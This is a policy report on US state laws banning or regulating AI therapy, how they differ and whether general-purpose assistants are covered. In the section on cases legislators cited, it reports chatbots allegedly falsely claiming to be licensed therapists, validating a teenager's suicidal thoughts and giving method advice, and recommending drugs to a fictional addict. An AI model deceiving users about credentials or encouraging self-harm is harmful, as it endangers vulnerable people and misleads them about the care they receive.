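# State bans on AI therapy and the behaviour of general-purpose assistants

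## Why states began to treat conversations with AI as therapy

Since 2025, several US states have passed laws restricting the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in mental health care. Some forbid anyone to provide or offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and others forbid companies to present an AI system as a therapist. Utah and Nevada passed their laws in the first half of 2025, and Illinois followed in August. The drafters mainly had in mind apps sold as AI therapists. But many people discuss their mental health with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and it is unclear whether a law about therapy covers those conversations. The main ideas in these laws come from how states already regulate human therapists.

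### Titles and practices

States, rather than the federal government, license therapists. A licensing board or government department decides who may enter a profession and can discipline or fine people who break its rules. California has one board for psychologists and another for marriage and family therapists, clinical counselors, clinical social workers and educational psychologists. In Illinois, the Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) does this work.

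Licensing laws provide title protection, which allows only licensed people to call themselves psychologists, and practice protection, which allows only licensed people to treat patients, whatever they call themselves. An unlicensed "wellness guide" who treats clients for depression violates only practice protection. California's psychology law bars anyone without a license from practicing psychology or claiming to be a psychologist, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI in psychotherapy.

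A software company can fix a title problem by rewriting its advertisements and stopping its system from claiming a license. Those changes don't fix a practice problem, which depends on what happens in the conversation. Practice is also much harder to define, because priests, friends and self-help books all comfort people in distress, and no state wants to license them. The California bill limits its definition to services meant to diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use disorder, and leaves out religious counseling and peer support. Much of what people ask of AI systems falls somewhere between comfort and treatment.

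### Therapy apps, companions and assistants

A therapy app is a product built and marketed to help with mental health. Woebot, launched in 2017, delivered cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a standard treatment that works by changing habits of thought, through replies its makers had scripted. In a small early study of 70 college students, those who used it for two weeks had significantly lower depression. The consumer app served roughly 1.5 million people before it closed in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the closure to trouble over Food and Drug Administration marketing authorization and competition from large language models such as ChatGPT.

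ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, which OpenAI offers for any task and does not market as mental health care. Companion chatbots are a different category, which California law defines as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters, is the most common example in the debate.

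Users pay little attention to these boundaries. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 US adults who used chatbots at least weekly for their mental or emotional health. The study was also open to users of purpose-built apps, but every participant used a general-purpose system. Most had come for help with work, school or planning and had drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. The study shows how a product can end up in a role its maker never advertised, but 18 volunteers, some of them recruited through flyers and TikTok, cannot show how common this is.

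### Where a company can shape the replies

All three kinds of product can use the same language model. They differ in how the company steers the model, which can be done in four places.

Before anyone uses a model, it learns from examples and graded answers which replies to prefer. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, found that Claude too often took the user's side in relationship disputes. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how the company invented such scenarios, had Claude write two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade the replies against the company's written principles.

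A usage policy sets out what users and business customers may do with an AI system. Claude's policy, for instance, prohibits sexually explicit content. A policy doesn't change the system's replies by itself, so the company has to enforce it by other means, such as training or closing accounts.

A model's behaviour also depends on instructions it receives at run time, usually out of the user's sight. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from Grow Therapy, a company that connects patients with licensed clinicians and runs an AI "coach" for use between sessions. Under these instructions, the model should support reflection and the practice of skills. It should not act as a therapist, diagnose or prescribe, and should send such questions to the user's own clinician. But the instructions also draw on CBT and other established psychotherapies,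 and present the techniques as practice between sessions. The instructions determine how the system describes itself, but they do not determine whether the activity counts as therapy.

Finally, a company can run a classifier, a separate model that monitors the conversation without taking part in it. Grow Therapy's classifier checks each message for signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis, partner violence and other dangers. If it finds a serious one, the software pauses the conversation, shows the 988 crisis line number and alerts the therapist. Such systems also raise false alarms. Clinicians reviewing the transcripts found that people with panic-like symptoms were getting crisis messages they did not need, and the company adjusted the thresholds. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an extension of this idea across conversations,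 in which a model trained for safety reasoning writes short notes about signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats.

### How many people use AI for emotional support

The best available evidence on how many US adults turn to chatbots for emotional support is *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. Asked whether they ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice", 10 percent of adults said yes, which is 20 percent of chatbot users. Only 4 percent of adults used them for companionship.

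KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, polled 1,343 adults at almost the same time and found that 16 percent had used AI for any information or advice about mental health or emotional wellbeing in the past year, a wider question than Pew's. Eleven percent of adults had looked up symptoms or conditions, 11 percent had sought advice or coping skills, and 9 percent had talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion. The last activity is the most like a therapy session, and its figure is close to Pew's.

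Young people use AI this way more than others do. Among adults under 30, Pew's figure rises to one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*) and KFF's to 28 percent. Pew found 12 percent among teenagers (Silberling 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). KFF also found that 30 percent of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14 percent of insured adults.

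Several surveys give much higher numbers, mostly because they count more kinds of use or survey a narrower group. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27 percent of adult internet users had "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI, a category broad enough to include advice on life decisions and rehearsals of romantic situations. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults sought emotional support, coping advice or similar help, but the study covered only people who already used generative AI. The share was almost half among users in severe psychological distress, which matters more for safety than the overall figure.

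The highest estimate is the least credible. In a December 2025 survey of 507 adults for George Mason University, 53.6 percent said they used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, according to Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*. Two months later, Pew found that only 49 percent of adults used chatbots for any purpose. The two results conflict unless the smaller George Mason sample leaned heavily toward people who already used AI.

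Company data show much lower percentages than the surveys because they count conversations instead of people. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9 percent of conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans as "affective", meaning personal exchanges prompted by an emotional or psychological need. The label covers coaching and advice about other people as well as counseling, and companionship and roleplay together made up under half a percent of conversations. In spring 2026 Anthropic put conversations seeking "personal guidance" at about 6 percent. The higher figure doesn't show that emotional use had doubled, because the newer category includes questions about careers (26 percent of it) and personal finance (11 percent) and leaves out people who simply want to talk. The low percentages are also consistent with the surveys, which would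 count someone who asks for help with code forty times and with a breakup once as an emotional user, even though only one of that person's 41 conversations would count as emotional in Anthropic's data.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.15 percent of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, these percentages came to 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people. By February 2026 the number of weekly users had passed 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). These worldwide estimates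 are rough. OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in method can change the results considerably, and that its detection system flags some harmless conversations. The estimates also do not show how many people treat ChatGPT as a therapist, since someone can mention suicide while asking for help with an essay.

### The cases legislators cited

In December 2024 the American Psychological Association (APA) wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, about "entertainment" chatbots that pose as companions or therapists. The APA argued that a chatbot that sounds human and claims to be human misleads people, who may then follow advice from an unqualified source. It said such chatbots may escape state licensing laws because they are not human. But it argued that because those laws exist to protect consumers, their ban on unqualified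 people calling themselves psychologists or acting as such should apply to chatbots too.

That argument is based on the purpose of licensing, covering both title and practice, and leaves open the possibility that the existing wording might not cover software. But the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that current law already prohibits psychotherapy delivered by AI, and that a new ban would probably duplicate it while getting in the way of useful screening tools. If they are right, California already had a ban but wasn't enforcing it.

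The APA's letter pointed to two lawsuits against Character.AI. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on the service. His mother alleges that the chatbot falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. In the other case, the parents of a Texas boy with autism, identified in court papers as J.F., allege that his conversations with a chatbot made him violent toward them and caused him to lose 20 pounds. One of the characters he talked to was a fictional psychologist that, according to the complaint, told him his childhood had been "robbed" from him.

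A later lawsuit alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated the suicidal thoughts of 16-year-old Adam Raine, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and gave him advice on methods before his death. The case was still pending in July 2026, when the California committee cited it. The committee's account does not mention ChatGPT claiming to be a therapist, so a rule about titles would not have covered the conduct the family describes. The case became public in late August 2025, too late to have influenced Illinois.

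The Illinois law began with complaints from social workers. State representative Bob Morgan, who sponsored it, said they brought him "story after story" of therapy bots giving bad and sometimes dangerous advice, according to Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy*. In one, a chatbot told a person with an addiction to take more drugs. When the governor signed the bill, the state's regulator cited a news report of a similar exchange, in which an AI therapist recommended "a small hit of meth to get through this week" to a former addict. The exchange was a test involving a fictional addict. The regulator's announcement, IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), did not name the chatbot. It said the law would also protect the jobs of the state's licensed providers.

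None of the three lawsuits involves an app sold as therapy. Vaile Wright, the APA's senior director of health care innovation, raised the same problem with the Illinois law soon after it passed. Wright told Marketplace that such bans do not address people who seek mental health support from ChatGPT and Character.AI, whose fine print already says they are not a therapeutic aid.

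## The four kinds of state law on AI therapy

Wright's objection applies to some of these laws more than others, because the states have forbidden different things. By December 2026 at least ten had passed laws on AI and mental health care. Illinois, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont have service bans, which forbid anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Nevada forbids companies to claim that an AI system can give professional care or to supply systems built to give it. Tennessee, Idaho and California have representation rules, which restrict only claims that an AI is a therapist or another licensed professional. Utah allows therapy chatbots and regulates how they operate.

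Suppose a company sells an app that leads people with depression through CBT exercises in conversation. The company calls the app a "wellness coach", tells users it is an AI, and employs no clinicians. The app probably breaks Nevada's law and may break Illinois's. It complies with Tennessee's new rule, and Utah would allow it under certain conditions.

### Service bans

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* as HB 1806, and it took effect when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on August 1, 2025. Under the act, no person or company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy or psychotherapy services" to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts them. The ban expressly includes services delivered through "Internet-based artificial intelligence", and it also applies to unlicensed people who treat clients.

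Because the ban covers providing therapy as well as advertising it, the company in the example cannot comply just by rewriting its website. It also has to determine whether its app provides therapy. The act defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". "Improve" is broader than "diagnose" or "treat". Yoga teachers and leaders of stress workshops also hope to improve people's mental health, so on a literal reading they would need a license. The act's stated purpose of protecting people who seek therapy from unqualified providers suggests a narrower reading, but the definition contains no such limit.

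Three exceptions help narrow the act's scope. Religious counseling is exempt if it is explicitly faith-based and no one presents it as clinical care. Peer support is also exempt, but the act defines it as help from individuals with lived experience of mental illness or addiction, which a chatbot does not have. The most important exception for software covers publicly available self-help materials and educational resources, as long as they "do not purport to offer therapy or psychotherapy services".

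The self-help exemption makes a law about practice depend partly on how a company describes its product. The company in the example could argue that its app is self-help because it never mentions therapy. The state could answer that "materials" means things like books and worksheets, and that a program that responds to each user's symptoms is a service. The act defines neither "self-help" nor "materials". The missing definitions also matter for general-purpose assistants, which the next section covers.

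The act also restricts how licensed professionals use AI. A therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect clients' emotions or mental states, or interact directly with clients in "any form of therapeutic communication". AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, but the rule on direct interaction has no similar exception for supervised use. A therapist in Illinois who gave clients a chatbot to practice CBT with between sessions would therefore seriously risk breaking the law, even if they read every transcript. The rule also makes it hard to offer products like Grow Therapy's coach, which alerts the therapist when it detects danger.

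These restrictions bind licensed professionals, but press accounts sometimes present them as general limits on AI. Lopopolo (2026), in *U.S. states are all over the map*, an overview for the business site Quartz, wrote that the Illinois law forbids an AI system to hold a therapy conversation with a client or read a client's emotions. The difference matters because the law defines therapeutic communication very broadly. The definition includes "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress, though only in a clinical or professional setting. If it governed every company, almost any friendly chatbot would risk violating the law. A company without clinicians instead faces the general ban on unlicensed therapy, which has its own definition.

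Therapists can still use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping records and drafting notes. If AI records or transcribes a session to produce those notes, the client must first receive written notice of the tool and its purpose, and must consent. Clicking "accept" on general terms of use does not count as consent.

The act's list of licensed professionals ends with anyone else the state authorizes to provide therapy, "except for a physician". The drafters may have wanted to exempt psychiatrists, who are physicians, from the limits on AI. But read literally, the exclusion also leaves psychiatrists out of the group who may offer therapy under the act, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

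IDFPR, the state's licensing department, can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each one, based on the harm done and the circumstances. The act does not explain how to count violations, so one app with a thousand users in Illinois might count as one violation or a thousand. For a large company, the number of violations matters more than the $10,000 maximum for each.

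Four more states adopted service bans in 2026. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), based on a Transparency Coalition report, noted that most of the new restrictions rely on states' power to license mental health professionals. Rhode Island's S 2197 is the closest to the Illinois law. It prohibits individuals and businesses from providing or advertising therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it, and it bars licensed providers from using AI to make independent therapeutic decisions or treatment plans. The governor signed it in June 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

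Vermont's law, in force since June 17, 2026, prohibits AI systems from delivering mental health services "independently". It may leave more room for supervised chatbots than Illinois's law does, since a system working under a clinician's direction is arguably not independent.

Maine's law forbids AI from providing therapy. It treats offering AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice, the category that includes deceptive selling, rather than as practicing a profession without a license. The legislature enacted the law in April, and it took effect on July 29, 2026.

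Colorado's law, in force since August 12, 2026, prohibits AI therapy chatbots and restricts how psychologists, counselors, social workers and other psychotherapy providers use AI. It belongs with the service bans because, according to Becker's, it forbids the chatbots themselves and not only their advertising.

### Nevada's test of what a system is built to do

Nevada acted before Illinois and took a different approach. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) took effect on July 1, 2025 and restricts "artificial intelligence providers" (anyone who operates or provides an AI system) in two ways.

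One is a representation rule, under which a provider may not state or imply that its system can give professional mental or behavioral health care, or that users can get such care by talking to it. The provider also may not call the system, or any avatar or feature of it, a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist, doctor or anything similar. The rule covers the company's advertising, and it covers the system's own statements only if the company "knowingly" causes or programs the system to make them. A company that writes "You are Dr. Lee, a licensed therapist" into its chatbot's instructions has clearly broken the rule. If a model invents a license mid-conversation, against its instructions, the company has a defense, at least until it learns that this keeps happening.

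The other restriction bars a provider from supplying a system that is "specifically programmed to provide a service or experience" that would count as professional mental health care if a human provided it. A regulator would ask what the company designed the system to do, and then whether a person doing the same thing would need a license. If so, the system is illegal.

The CBT app in the example probably fails both steps. The company built it to treat depression, and a person who did the same would be practicing psychology or counseling. Calling the app a wellness coach does not change what it is programmed to do. The word "specifically" matters most for general-purpose systems, since a company can say it programmed such a system to answer questions in general.

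Nevada defines professional care as the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of mental illnesses and emotional or behavioral disorders, as licensed providers typically perform it. This is narrower than Illinois's definition because it leaves out services that merely improve someone's mood, but wider because "prevention" could include an app that teaches healthy people coping skills so that they do not become depressed.

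The Nevada self-help exemption also differs from the Illinois one in what it covers. Illinois exempts self-help materials themselves, while Nevada exempts any "advertisement, statement or representation" about self-help products that do not purport to provide professional care. Read literally, the Nevada exemption protects the marketing of a self-help app but does not settle whether the app itself is legal. A company could truthfully advertise its product as self-help and still face a claim that it had specifically programmed the product to deliver treatment.

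Unlike Illinois, Nevada does not exempt services conducted by a licensed professional from its product ban. It expressly exempts only systems that help clinicians with administrative tasks such as scheduling, billing and managing session notes. Clinicians may not use AI in providing care directly to a patient, and they must check the accuracy of any notes or analysis it produces for them. A clinician who breaks these rules commits unprofessional conduct and faces discipline from the relevant licensing board. The law also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counselors, psychologists and social workers, though school staff may use AI under a policy that the state's education department must write.

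The maximum penalty for AI providers is $15,000 per violation. The state's Division of Public and Behavioral Health investigates but has to sue to recover the money, whereas the Illinois department can impose a penalty itself after a hearing.

The legislature seems to have accepted that people will keep using AI for their mental health regardless of what the law bars companies from selling. It ordered the same division to publish best practices for people who use AI for relief from a mental health condition, including when to see a professional instead.

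### Rules on titles and advertising

Tennessee's SB 1580, in force since July 1, 2026, covers much less. According to Becker's Behavioral Health, the law bars anyone from building or offering an AI system that presents itself, in advertising or otherwise, as a qualified mental health professional. *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*, an update from the legislative tracking service MultiState, reported that Idaho passed a similar law in the same week of spring 2026. Under such laws, the CBT app can keep treating depression as long as neither the company nor the app claims professional status.

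California's AB 489, passed by the legislature in 2025, extends the state's existing protection of professional titles to AI. It covers health care generally, so it applies to chatbots that pose as nurses as well as those that pose as psychologists. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law forbids terms that suggest a licensed human is providing the care or advice, and it applies to the "advertising or functionality" of an AI system. "Functionality" includes what the system tells users during a conversation. The committee's summary mentions no requirement that the company acted knowingly. If the law has none, it is stricter than Nevada's for a company whose model invents credentials.

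The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) explained that each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation. This partly settles how to count violations, which Illinois left open. A chatbot that introduces itself as a psychologist in 500 conversations has produced at least 500 violations. The Board also explained that the relevant licensing board can seek an injunction, a restraining order or other remedies.

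Representation rules are easier for companies to follow than service bans, because a company can test whether its chatbot claims to be a therapist and train it not to. They also directly address the false claim to a license alleged in the Setzer case. But they don't cover the rest of the conversation, so a chatbot that never claims to be a therapist can still give a suicidal person terrible advice. In an April 2026 analysis of a new bill, SB 903, California's Senate privacy committee noted that concerns about chatbots posing as licensed doctors and psychologists remained despite the recent legislation.

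### Utah's permission with duties

Utah's HB 452 applies to chatbots built to hold private conversations like those a person might have with a licensed therapist, if a reasonable user would think they offer therapy. Lopopolo noted that the law excludes scripted tools, such as guided meditation apps, and systems that only direct people to a human therapist. Under the reasonable-user test, the CBT app could be covered even though its maker avoids the word "therapy". The law imposes duties on covered apps but does not ban them.

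The chatbot must identify itself as AI before a user starts, again if the user returns after a week away, and whenever someone asks. The company must label any advertisement in the conversation and may not use what people type to choose which ones they see. It also may not sell users' health information or messages, or share them with outsiders. Illinois's act, by contrast, protects the confidentiality of communications with licensed professionals but adds no such protection for people who confide in an app.

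A company that writes a thorough safety policy and files it with Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can also earn an affirmative defense against a claim that it practiced therapy without a license. An affirmative defense defeats a claim even if the accusation is true. This one would be pointless if software could never break a licensing law, so Utah's legislature must have thought that ordinary licensing law might apply to chatbots.

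This gives a company a reason to plan for safety that the Illinois law does not. In Illinois, a therapy app with excellent crisis procedures is no more legal than a reckless one, although the department could take the lack of harm into account when setting a penalty. But how much a policy protects users depends on whether the company follows it and whether the state checks. The defense covers only claims of unlicensed practice, so it would not help a company that sold its users' data or faced a lawsuit over a user's death. The division can fine companies up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can impose penalties of up to $5,000, both well below the Illinois and Nevada maximums.

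### Why the counts disagree

Sources give different counts of the states that "ban AI therapy". *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. MultiState's April map showed five states with enacted laws: Idaho, Illinois, Nevada, Tennessee and Utah. In July, Lopopolo wrote that "at least six states" had moved against such chatbots: Illinois, Nevada, Utah, New York, Texas and Pennsylvania.

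The counts differ partly because four of the service bans passed after MultiState drew its map, and partly because the sources counted different things. MultiState counted laws of any kind on therapy chatbots, including Utah's, which permits them. Lopopolo also counted New York's law on companion chatbots, and counted Texas and Pennsylvania, where officials had acted against companies under much older laws.

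Ruder's list is the hardest to defend, because it includes Tennessee. Under Tennessee's law, a company may provide AI therapy if its system does not pose as a professional. If such a law counts as a ban, Idaho and California should also be on the list, and the total is nine. If a ban has to forbid the service or the product, Tennessee does not belong on the list, and the total is six. Only five of those six laws are in force in December 2026, because Rhode Island's takes effect in January.

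The table sets out all ten laws. A dash marks a detail that the summaries by Becker's and MultiState do not give.

| State | Conduct forbidden | Who must comply | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Providing, advertising or offering therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Any person or company, with further limits on licensed professionals | $10,000 per violation | IDFPR | August 1, 2025 |
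| Colorado | AI therapy chatbots, and specified uses of AI by clinicians | Psychotherapy providers, among others | — | — | August 12, 2026 |
| Maine | Offering AI therapy without a licensed professional | Anyone who offers it | —, but the offense is an unfair trade practice | — | July 29, 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Providing or advertising therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Individuals and businesses, with further limits on licensed providers | — | — | January 1, 2027 |
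| Vermont | Independent delivery of mental health services by AI | — | — | — | June 17, 2026 |
| Nevada | Claiming that AI can give professional care, and supplying systems specifically programmed to give it | AI providers, with separate rules for clinicians and public schools | $15,000 per violation | Division of Public and Behavioral Health | July 1, 2025 |
| Tennessee | Developing or deploying AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional | People and organizations | — | — | July 1, 2026 |
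| Idaho | Chatbots presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals | — | — | — | —, enacted in spring 2026 |
| California (AB 489) | Implying that a licensed professional is providing an AI system's care or advice | Developers and deployers of AI | Injunctions and other remedies in licensing law | Licensing boards | January 1, 2026 |
| Utah | Operating a therapy chatbot without the required disclosures, or selling users' data | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | $2,500 per violation, or up to $5,000 in court | Division of Consumer Protection | May 7, 2025 |

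### The California bill that almost everyone voted for

California nearly went further than AB 489. In January 2026, Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 903, whose name and wording closely resembled the Illinois act's. Digests of the bill's successive versions show that it originally barred anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it. State officials could have imposed civil penalties. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) still described the April version as a ban on providing therapy without a license, and recommended supporting it if Padilla made changes.

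By June the bill had a narrower ban, which prohibited companies from advertising or "otherwise purporting to offer" psychotherapy that they delivered through companion chatbots, including by claiming that the chatbot was a therapist. The other restrictions applied to the use of AI within psychotherapy services. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this draft regulated AI only as a support tool, and so implied that handing psychotherapy over to AI entirely was unrestricted. In July the author agreed to amend the bill so that any company that "provides or facilitates psychotherapy services" could use AI only for administrative or supplementary support.

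The final text therefore went further than an advertising rule but was less direct than the Illinois ban. Without a licensed professional's review and approval, AI could not make therapeutic decisions, produce diagnoses or treatment plans, detect emotions, or judge how urgently someone needed care. It also needed that review and approval to hold therapeutic conversations with patients, unless the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared the tool for that use and the tool complied with federal health privacy law. This exception would have given therapy apps a legal route to the market through clinical evidence, and no other state law described here has one like it.

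Unlike the Illinois act, the bill also covered clinics that required their therapists to use an AI tool. It made the clinic responsible for making sure the tool complied, and a therapist would not face discipline for a feature that only the employer could control.

Some descriptions of the bill did not reflect these changes. When it passed, Senator Steve Padilla's office announced in *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* that the bill would prohibit AI from "providing or advertising" therapy. A few weeks earlier, the CalMatters report *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (Ibarra, 2026) had described it more accurately as a ban on advertising chatbots as therapy, along with rules for AI in formal health settings.

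LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 in May and the Assembly 74 to 1 on August 30. The Senate approved the Assembly's changes 40 to 0 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30.

The bill's four sponsors were the National Union of Healthcare Workers, the California Behavioral Health Association, and the state associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists. They pointed to companies already selling "AI therapists", including Wysa, TherapistGPT and Abby. They argued that AI cannot reliably recognize a crisis or the subtle cues that clinicians learn to notice, and that software, unlike a licensed therapist, is not accountable to a board. Joy Alafia, head of the marriage and family therapists' association, added that chatbots can worsen psychotic episodes or simply validate what a client says. Ilana Marcucci-Morris,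 a union member and therapist at Kaiser Permanente, said in an earlier release from Senator Steve Padilla's office that AI was already recommending the wrong type of treatment for Kaiser patients.

These groups know the work well, but they also represent people whose jobs the bill would have protected. Padilla's office noted that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, and used the shortage to explain why people turn to chatbots. The shortage also makes it less certain that someone who loses access to a chatbot will find a therapist instead.

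The opponents included the state's hospital and medical associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade group TechNet, and the telehealth companies Teladoc and TimelyCare. All of them took the position "oppose unless amended". No developer of a general-purpose assistant was listed under its own name. The hospitals and doctors argued that licensing law already prohibits AI psychotherapy, and that the bill would restrict screening and scheduling tools that help patients reach the right care in time.

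The legislature gave them part of what they wanted. The final text let AI schedule appointments, advise a person with serious concerns to see a professional, and give and score a standard questionnaire. But AI could not use the score to tell a patient, or anyone else, how urgent the case was. If a clinic had 200 new patients fill in a depression questionnaire online, software could add up the scores and send them to a clinician, but it could not move the most worrying patients to the front of the line until a licensed professional had approved that decision.

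Newsom's objection resembled the hospitals'. *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic newsletter article by Azra Bihorac, reports that he criticized the breadth of the restrictions in his veto message, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening decisions. He invited further work on preserving professional judgment without all of the bill's requirements. On this account, the veto was mainly about how clinics use AI, and it does not show that Newsom wanted companies to be free to sell chatbots as therapists. A bill that restricted only that practice might have survived, although much of it would have repeated AB 489.

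Both houses had passed SB 903 by more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but California's legislature rarely does so.

Newsom did sign two related bills. SB 503 requires companies that build or use AI systems to find and reduce certain risks of bias. Bihorac explained that AB 1979 requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgment when software informs their decisions. It also bars AI from performing on its own any functions the law reserves for licensed professionals, and it brings health care chatbots under California's medical confidentiality law.

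AB 1979 protects some of the same things as SB 903 without requiring a professional to approve each screening decision. Its ban on AI performing licensed functions could also apply outside clinics if regulators read it as covering a chatbot that treats depression. But it does not define psychotherapy or mention advertising AI therapists. For an app sold directly to the public, the clearest California rule is still AB 489, which governs what the app can be presented as.

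## Whether a general-purpose assistant counts as providing therapy

An ordinary conversation about anxiety with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is probably not therapy under the Illinois and Nevada laws. Utah's law is more likely to cover these assistants, but it regulates them rather than banning them. No court or agency appears to have published a decision on whether any of the three laws covers a general-purpose assistant, so these conclusions depend on the wording of the statutes and on how lawyers, scholars and officials read it.

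### Two Illinois rules that commentators run together

Section 20(a) of the Illinois act bans anyone from offering therapy without a licensed professional. Section 20(b) limits what licensed professionals may let AI do. The act defines a licensed professional as an individual who holds a state license. A company such as OpenAI cannot be one, so of the two sections, only 20(a) can apply to it.

Sections 20(a) and 20(b) also depend on different terms. Section 20(a) concerns "therapy or psychotherapy services", meaning services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health. The list that mentions reassurance and empathy defines "therapeutic communication", the term used in section 20(b). An exchange counts as therapeutic communication only if it takes place "in a clinical or professional setting" and someone intends it to diagnose, treat or address a mental,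 emotional or behavioral concern. The act does not define such a setting, but a user's home seems unlikely to qualify when no clinician is involved.

Most people who use AI for therapy or companionship do so without a therapist, and section 20(b) does not apply to them or to the company whose assistant they use. Commentators who merge the two sections describe a much wider ban. Taft's *New Illinois Law Restricts AI Use in Therapy Sessions*, a law firm's summary, lists the limits from section 20(b) as things that AI itself may not do. It also cites a study that ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, and concludes that the act significantly restricts that use in Illinois.

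*Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025), from the law firm Orrick, reads the act in two ways. Its question-and-answer section concludes that the act "appears to prohibit" chatbots from interacting directly with end users. Its closing advice limits the ban to therapeutic communication with clients in a clinical or professional setting, which is much closer to the text. The state regulator, IDFPR, also made the act's scope less clear when it announced that the act "prohibits anyone from using AI to provide mental health and therapeutic decision-making", which combines the people bound by section 20(a) with conduct from section 20(b).

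Some lawyers have described the Illinois act more narrowly, as restricting the use of AI by licensed professionals (Ceriotti and Fowler, *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*). On that description alone, the act would not affect a company without clinicians. DLA Piper's *A legislative and enforcement outlook for mental health chatbots* (2025) distinguishes this restriction from the act's general ban and notes that the ban covers more than AI.

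A practical reason to reject the merged reading is that it would make OpenAI's system for spotting signs of suicidal planning illegal in Illinois, under an act meant to protect people in distress. Section 20(b) also forbids licensed professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states", and the merged reading would apply that rule to every company. The rule may go too far even for licensed professionals. *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (2025), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal training, suggested that it could stop mental health professionals who run online communities from using standard moderation tools.

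A general-purpose assistant can still come under section 20(b) through a clinician. If a licensed counselor tells a client to practice CBT with ChatGPT between sessions, the counselor has arguably allowed AI to engage in therapeutic communication with a client. The counselor, not OpenAI, would face the penalty. Talking with a client about a chatbot the client already uses is presumably fine, but the Illinois act has no clause about this. The April version of California's SB 903 did, according to the California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *Mental health professionals* (2026).

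### The argument for covering assistants in Illinois

That leaves section 20(a). If the state wanted to use it against the maker of a general-purpose assistant, its argument would go roughly like this:

1. Talking a user through anxiety or grief is a service that improves the user's mental health, or tries to.
2. A service provided to "improve" mental health is therapy under the act, even if it neither diagnoses nor treats a disorder.
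3. The company provides that service to the public in Illinois through Internet-based AI.
4. The company knows that people use its assistant this way.
5. No licensed professional conducts these conversations, and no exemption applies.

The argument depends mostly on the word "improve". California's drafters copied the Illinois definition almost word for word but limited SB 903 to services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's "mental health or substance use disorder condition". Under that wording, a service for people without a condition is probably not psychotherapy. The Illinois definition has no such limit, so read literally it includes a chat that leaves a healthy person feeling calmer.

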